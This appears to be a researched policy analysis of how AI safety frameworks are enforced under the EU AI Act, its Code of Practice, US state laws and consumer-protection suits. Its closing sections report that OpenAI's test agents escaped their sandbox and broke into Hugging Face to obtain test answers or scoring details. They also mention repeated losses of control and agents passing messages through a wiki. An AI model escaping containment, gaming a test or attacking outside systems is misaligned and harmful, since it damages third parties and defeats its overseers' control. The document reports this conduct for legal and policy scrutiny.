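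The threshold finding may still have influenced the delays, which came soon afterwards. The 14-day wait applies to the same kind of research as the threshold. But any connection depended on Anthropic's judgement, because the policy did not require a delay when the company reported crossing a threshold. Anthropic also did not cite a threshold when it delayed its work.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. He expects more from the shorter 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all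 white-collar work by about four. These figures come from his group's model and are very uncertain. They don't really contradict Amodei, who was describing how the delay would affect Anthropic, not when dangerous AI would arrive.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer hopelessly small. He calculates that it would add only 84 days, even if there were six more generations of models before Anthropic lost control and nobody made any progress during the waits. He thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible.

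The 14-day wait is small, but it is more like a circuit breaker than anything in Anthropic's policy. It has a set length, a fairly clear starting point and a specific action. It also ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has found the model to be safe. Anthropic still decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts. It has not written the wait into the policy, and on 2 December it still listed version 3.4 of the policy as current. As things stand, Anthropic could end the trial without the board vote and published notice that a policy change requires.

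## The EU code of practice and the AI Act behind it

Anthropic could drop its promise to pause because no outsider had the power to hold it to the policy. But it has made a similar promise in the European Union, where a regulator has some power over it. In 2025, Anthropic and most other leading developers signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to proceed with a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, but it explains how to meet binding duties in the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach those duties and to tell them to take a model off the market.

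### The duties of model providers and the compute threshold

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Article 53 requires the provider, the company that puts such a model on the EU market, to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data.

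Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate its systemic risks;
- report serious incidents without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

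The act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider can try to show that its model doesn't carry systemic risk, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk because of its capabilities. Classification by either route brings duties but doesn't require anyone to stop training or selling the model.

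A halt at this threshold would make little sense. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter expected the duties to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. But in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Most of those models would be well behind the leading ones. The drafters wanted the Commission to update the threshold, make it easier to contest, or consider measures of capability as well.

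### What signing the code does

The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, after independent experts spent nine months drafting it. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

A provider can rely on the code to show that it complies with the act. AI Data Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the promised benefits as less paperwork and more legal certainty than other ways of proving compliance. But the act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for European technical standards, and under the code's own terms, following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The Commission could therefore still find that a company had broken the law even if it had followed every measure in the code.

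About two dozen companies were on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No large Chinese developer was on the list.

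In practice, the code has some force even over companies that refused to sign it, because the act still applies to them. Meta has the same duties as Google but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its measures with those in the code and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, concludes from the regulator's first letters that it likewise expects providers to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters another way.

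### How a signatory decides whether to proceed

The safety chapter, published as Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), turns the general duty to assess and mitigate risk into a procedure. A signatory must complete it at least once before it puts a model on the market:

1. **Write a framework.** The company describes how it will assess risks and which safeguards it will need at each level. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
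2. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory has to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others and work out scenarios for how the harm could happen.
3. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of each harm.
4. **Compare the results with its acceptance criteria.** For the four named risks, these must include risk tiers defined by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the model's present level.
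5. **Add a safety margin.** The margin must allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities, for improvements after testing, and for safeguards that users find ways around.
6. **Decide.** The company may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", improve the safeguards and repeat the assessment.
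7. **Report.** By the time the model is on the market, the AI Office should normally have a report that justifies the decision and lists foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail.

Reaching a tier doesn't in itself require a halt. A company may decide that a very capable model is acceptable because its safeguards are strong, as OpenAI did with Astra under its own framework. A company must hold back only if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable.

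The company also sets the criteria and has to justify them. The tiers must be measurable, but the code doesn't prescribe any figures. Risk estimates can be entirely verbal, such as "moderate", or "unlikely" combined with "high" impact. But signatories have to estimate both probability and severity, which is more than the companies' own frameworks required.

The list of conditions in the final report is potentially the most useful part. A company might write, for example, that its case for releasing a model would fail if outsiders found a reliable way around a particular filter. If they did, the company would have to update the report and reassess the model. It would not automatically have to suspend sales in the meantime, but the AI Office would have a specific statement to hold it to.

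### The Commission's powers

The code, but not the AI Act, has companies promise to proceed only if the risk is acceptable. The Act instead gives the Commission powers it can use if a company handles its risks badly. The Commission can demand documents under Article 91 and test a model, or appoint experts to test it, under Article 92.

Article 93 lets the Commission go further "where necessary and appropriate". According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may request that a provider:

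- comply with its duties under Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU;
- mitigate a risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Act makes a request for mitigation depend on an evaluation but sets no such condition for a recall, even though a recall is far more drastic. In practice the Commission would still need strong evidence, because the company could challenge a recall in the EU's courts. The Commission would also have to first give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter was urgent.

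The AI Office can start a structured dialogue with the company before requesting a measure. If the company offers to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This is the most direct way to make a voluntary promise binding under the act, but it applies only to the promises in the company's offer, not the rest of its framework.

A company that ignores a request from the Commission risks a fine. *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the act's rules on models, refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers. It must take commitments under the code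 into account when it sets the amount.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers of new models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), they went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that weren't already in informal contact with the office.

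On 11 September, when asked about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's Astra. Regnier also discussed an incident report from OpenAI about agents that had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but he wouldn't say when the Commission had received it. The date matters because the act requires prompt reporting. Under the code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

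In October, the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents had broken into outside organisations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices.

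Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies (both quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after gaining its new powers, the Commission had announced no fine under Article 101 and no order to restrict or withdraw a model.

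Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that these cases raise the question of whether the act covers models that escape from tests at all. The act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Some lawyers think this exemption puts the incidents out of the Commission's reach, while Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

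The answer will affect how much of the code is backed by law. Signatories promise to stop developing a model if its risks are unacceptable, and the code's drafters interpret the duty to manage risk as covering development before release. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may not be able to enforce that part of the promise until the model is on the market. The Commission may still have authority over a model used only inside a company, though. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) suggests that the exception for purely internal use doesn't apply to a model with systemic risk if the company has built it into a system and put that system into service.

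### How the act halts other systems

Article 5 of the act prohibits some uses of AI outright, without requiring a risk assessment first. It bans, for example, AI that exploits people's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The ban depends on what the system does, so a provider can't keep it on the market by adding safeguards or arguing that the risk is low. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, and for large companies the higher figure applies.

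High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, are legal if they meet the act's requirements. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system doesn't meet them must immediately fix, withdraw, disable or recall it. A company or public body that uses the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

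If the provider doesn't act, market surveillance authorities in each member state can. These are the same kind of regulators that remove unsafe toys from shops. Under Article 79, an authority that finds a risky system in breach can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline the authority sets, of no more than 15 working days. If the company still does too little, the authority must provisionally prohibit or restrict the system or take it off the national market. This is much closer to a real stop rule than anything for general-purpose models, because there is a deadline and an official must act when it passes. The process still depends on an official finding a breach rather than on a numerical threshold.

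These national powers don't extend to the models themselves. The Commission has exclusive jurisdiction over those, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains.

The EU postponed the high-risk rules in its 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, and added new prohibitions. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, gives the revised dates, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the deadline for older models:

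| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates sexual content without the subject's consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |
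| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products |

Providers have no duty under Article 20 to withdraw a faulty hiring system until December 2027 at the earliest. National regulators may need the time. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would serve as their single point of contact, but only eight had done so by March 2026.

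### When a model passes its maker's own limit

Suppose a signatory sells a model that can plan and carry out an entire cyberattack. The company's framework classes that ability as an unacceptable risk unless the safeguards block 99% of attempts to use it. The company adds a margin of half a percentage point because its tests may miss some ways around the safeguards, so they must block 99.5% of attempts in testing. After an upgrade, testers find that the safeguards block only 95%.

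Under the code, the company must keep the upgrade off the market while it improves the safeguards and assesses the model again. If the upgrade is already out, the company must restrict, withdraw or recall it as necessary. The company must also update its report and give the AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming the update.

Suppose the company leaves the upgrade on sale. It has broken the code, but that isn't an offence in itself, and the act doesn't make 99% a legal limit. Article 55 does require the company to adequately assess and mitigate systemic risk, and its own framework would be strong evidence that it has not. It could argue that the limit was too cautious, but it would have to explain why it had told the regulator otherwise.

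Only the Commission could then tell the company to stop. The AI Office might learn of the problem from the company's report, a whistleblower or a customer's complaint. It could demand the test results, run its own tests and open a dialogue, in which the company might offer to suspend the upgrade. If the dialogue failed, the Commission could request a restriction or withdrawal under Article 93, and fine the company if it refused. A national regulator could ask the Commission to act but could not itself withdraw the model.

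Each of these steps depends on a decision, and the act sets no deadline for the Commission to make the last one. The upgrade could stay on sale for weeks or months in the meantime. The important difference from the companies' own frameworks is that someone outside the company can eventually make that decision for it.

### Whether self-set criteria empty the duty

A company could, however, follow the code faithfully and never have to hold back a model if it set its limit at 90% instead of 99%, or defined its highest tiers so that no model was likely to reach them. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other civil society groups complain that the act's most demanding obligations rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify those declarations, including reported computing power and test results.

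CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, partly answers the objection by arguing that companies must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, so they can't simply adjust their tolerance when they want to release a model. But the code also allows a company to update its framework, as long as it records how and why. If a company loosened a limit shortly before a release, the AI Office could trace the change through that record, though the code requires no waiting period.

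A company that signs the code sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them. The AI Office can reject the justification, because following the code isn't conclusive proof of compliance with the AI Act. Article 55 requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk, so staying within a limit they chose themselves isn't enough. The office can also compare signatories. If four companies treated a 95% score as unacceptable and a fifth accepted 90%, the fifth would have to explain the difference.

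This answer is legally convincing, but it requires a regulator that can challenge companies about their own models. The chapter's drafters called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit. The unit that evaluates models had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The act and the code set no numerical limits, so those staff would have to show that a company's criteria were inadequate, not just that it had exceeded a limit. The Commission has not yet announced rejecting any company's criteria.

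## State laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that holds large AI developers to their own safety frameworks. Each law requires a developer to publish a framework and makes it unlawful to depart from it, but leaves most of the content, including the safety limit, to the developer. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its framework, which makes once-voluntary promises enforceable. The EU's code of practice works in a similar way, but the Commission can reject a company's criteria for acceptable risk. None of the three state laws clearly gives an official that power.

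### SB 53, clause by clause

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first of these laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The compute threshold is ten times the EU's and includes later fine-tuning.

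Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about new models, report incidents and avoid false statements. They don't need a framework, though, and the act's penalty clause doesn't mention them. A larger developer's framework needs to cover only models above the compute threshold, so it can leave out a very capable model trained with less computation. This gap will grow if training becomes more efficient. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions.

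The central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act counts only incidents in which the model:

- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
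- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights, and how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The act sets no minimum standard for any of them. For example, a company must define capability thresholds, but it doesn't have to set any at which it would stop.

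When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. It can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but must describe and justify the redactions.

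The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show materially increased catastrophic risk. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the limit to actual harm among several changes that narrowed the bill before it passed. This limit mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's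 agents broke into Hugging Face without triggering the law's disclosure rules, according to a Politico report summarised in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished the employee anyway.

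A large developer that violates its own framework, misleads the public or fails to report an incident faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the current maximum for one violation is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with up to 3% under the EU's AI Act.

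### How a company can lower its own duty

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and can change it at any time without anyone's approval. If a change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to meet any standard beyond the general ban on false statements.

Suppose a company's framework requires outside testing before it releases any model that can automate cyberattacks. If the company skips the test and releases the model anyway, it breaks the law. If it first deletes the requirement and truthfully gives competition as the reason, it probably doesn't. The 30-day period might let it publish the change after the release, although a court could decide that the old version still applied until the change was published.

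A company that changes its framework must do so publicly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause, which gives critics and customers a chance to object. A company can also choose which promises to put in the document the law covers. Anthropic, for example, covers some of its legal duties in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

### What New York and Illinois do differently

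New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy much of California's text, including the compute and revenue thresholds. The main differences are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the framework duty | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
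| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Filing required before deployment | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year, from January 2027 |

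The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that produced New York's final text, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires only a description. New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can write rules under the act, including further reporting requirements. The office could therefore demand more information without new legislation, but the act doesn't expressly let it decide how safe a model must be.

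The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares the three states' laws in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) and considers the audit the most significant difference in Illinois. The firm also says Illinois goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous channel for whistleblowers with monthly updates, but California's SB 53 already requires both.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires auditors to have demonstrated competence and access to unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure rules, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary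 and a redacted copy of the report.

These rules address some of audit firms' criticisms of the White House accord, but they leave unclear whether an auditor's other consulting work counts as a financial interest. Such consulting was the problem with Arthur Andersen's work for Enron.

Congress had not displaced these laws by August 2026, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced that July, would set a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

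### Two bans that did not survive

Legislators in California and New York had earlier passed bills to ban the release of models that were too dangerous. The first, California's *SB 1047* (2024), would have prohibited a developer from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down a model promptly, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and to describe in their safety protocols the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown. Each developer would therefore have had to write something close to a stop rule, but would have chosen the conditions itself. The shutdown requirement covered only models under the developer's control, because a company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded.

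OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) quotes his warning that the bill could create a "false sense of security" because it targeted large, expensive models and left out smaller, specialised ones. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

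These objections don't fully explain why he signed SB 53 a year later, since that law also selects models by size. But crude selection does less harm in a disclosure law than in a ban, because a company with a harmless model loses only the time it takes to publish a report and can still release the model.

New York's ban got further, because the governor signed it. The first version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The attorney general could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction ordering the company to take the model out of use. The halt would have been discretionary,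 because the court would first have had to decide whether the risk was unreasonable.

Lawmakers passed this version in June 2025. After lobbying by the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed to scale it back, according to *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025). She signed the original that December on the understanding that legislators would make her changes the following year. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That version repealed the entire earlier text, including the ban and the attorney general's power under the act to seek an injunction.

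### Whether a state can now halt a deployment

None of the three laws expressly allows a state to take a model off the market because it is dangerous. The closest provision is in New York and Illinois, where from January 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but nothing about whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid fees.

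A company's own framework can require it to stop, even though the statute does not. If OpenAI ignored its framework's instruction to halt development at the Critical level, California's attorney general could seek a fine. The threat of a fine makes the commitment much stronger than it was before 2026, but $1 million might not deter a company that expected a new model to earn billions. OpenAI could also amend the instruction before acting against it.

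California's unfair competition law may offer another way to halt a deployment. It lets courts issue injunctions against unlawful business practices, and SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place. The attorney general could argue that releasing a model in breach of a framework is such a practice. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

Some of the lawmakers behind these acts have since asked developers to act voluntarily. Around the time OpenAI released Astra, Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, and colleagues from New York and Illinois called on frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" in a press release from Wiener's office.

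OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. It wanted developers to also monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to tighten security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said such rules could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, but that the protections might still be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). For now, the $500 million threshold spares start-ups most of the cost.

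The proposal would not have given California the power to halt a model either. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane called for a pause mechanism, but in a national law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity on the company's framework. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required.

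The clause at issue requires special safeguards against misalignment for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the clause, which it said required the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. It also said, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no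 definitive way to measure this.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

That last argument is the strongest, because SB 53 gives companies an easy way to correct a badly worded framework. Also, the act's good-faith exception covers only what a company tells the public, not a failure to follow the framework. Still, a court might hesitate to fine a company for breaking a rule that could reasonably mean two things.

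The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no outcome was public by early December 2026. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

### Whether these laws reward vague promises

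Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little: a company adopts a safety plan of its choice, changes it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that writes "we will stop" can keep going anyway and pay a fine, while one that writes only that it "may" stop, as xAI does, can leave a dangerous system running without breaking that clause.

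Supporters of these laws can answer that a vague framework also has drawbacks for the company. Anyone can compare it with a competitor's, and the company has to publish a summary of its test results when it releases a model. If those results look alarming and the framework doesn't specify a clear response, the company has to explain itself to customers and the press. The Codex dispute provides some evidence for this. A small watchdog found the apparent breach within days, and OpenAI had to explain publicly how it read the clause, so it will be harder for the company to call the same wording ambiguous next time.

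Audits should help with some kinds of vagueness. An auditor in Illinois might find that a company never decided who reviews its safeguards, and would have to assess that weakness in its internal controls. But the auditor measures compliance against a framework the company wrote. If the framework says the company "may consider" a pause, the auditor can't report a failure to pause as a deviation. New York's requirement for detail could be more useful here, since the attorney general can seek a penalty if a framework doesn't comply, but no one can test the requirement before 2027.

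The objection is therefore stronger for promises to halt than for promises to test and report. Disclosure makes it harder to hide a bad result, but a company can still avoid committing in advance to stop because of one. A legislature could largely fix this, without choosing a limit itself, by requiring every framework to state the conditions under which the company would halt. California's legislature passed such a requirement in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed the bill.

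## Lawsuits over safety promises and the Hugging Face attack

Older, more general laws can also apply to a company's safety promises. Consumer-protection laws forbid businesses to mislead the public on any subject, and public-nuisance law lets a state act against a danger to the community. In 2026, California, Florida and a group of eight states used such laws to sue OpenAI, and four nonprofits used California's laws to ask for a freeze on frontier AI. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on whether any of these claims is sound.

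### How deception law applies to a promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under a policy statement that the FTC issued in 1983, deception has three elements:

1. A company said something, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers.
2. Those consumers were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
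3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone lost money. So a voluntary safety policy can create legal risk even if it isn't a contract, because its statements about what the company does can be false.

The FTC's 2021 case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, shows that deception law can take an AI model out of use. Everalbum had told users that it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, who had no way to turn it off, and that the company had kept photos it had promised to delete. Everalbum settled without a fine, but it had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had built from users' photos. However, the FTC objected to how Everalbum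 had used people's data, not to any danger from the models, and no court tested the allegations.

The FTC is now looking at frontier developers too. On 14 October 2026, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader than deception. It covers business practices of three kinds, which lawyers call its prongs:

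- **Unlawful** practices break some other law. The court borrows that law and treats a breach of it as a breach of the Unfair Competition Law as well.
- **Unfair** practices can be illegal even if no other law forbids them. California's courts disagree about the test. Some weigh the harm to consumers against the benefits of the practice, while others ask whether it offends a policy that the legislature has already adopted.
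- **Fraudulent** practices are likely to deceive the public. This is easier to prove than ordinary fraud, because the attorney general doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive or that any particular person believed it.

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents running on these models escaped and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to California's complaint as summarised in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

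OpenAI acknowledged much of this on 26 August. It said its models had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. It also said the incident had not affected customer data. It presumably meant its own customers' data, because Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

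Hugging Face concluded that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which investigated in August, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. By either account, the agents attacked a real company to improve their results on a test.

### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September and sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls.

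In the complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in sandboxes, meaning isolated research environments, that were secure enough to stop them breaking out and doing damage;
- it ran its experimental sessions under strict control and with constant oversight.

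Bonta alleges that OpenAI left safeguards out of its experimental models or removed them, and broke its own internal policies. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

The claim about oversight looks like the strongest part of the deception case. If OpenAI told people that it watched these tests constantly, it will have difficulty explaining why the victim noticed the attack first. The claim about sandboxes is harder to challenge, because the escape proves that the sandbox failed in July, but not that OpenAI had reason to doubt it when it made the statement. A court would also need OpenAI's exact words, since the list above is the state's description of them.

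According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. Companies have no general duty to publish every failure, but the omission could be deceptive if what OpenAI did publish led reasonable people to think they had the full picture. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, but the state can't easily tell because, it alleges, OpenAI refused to give details. The state says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

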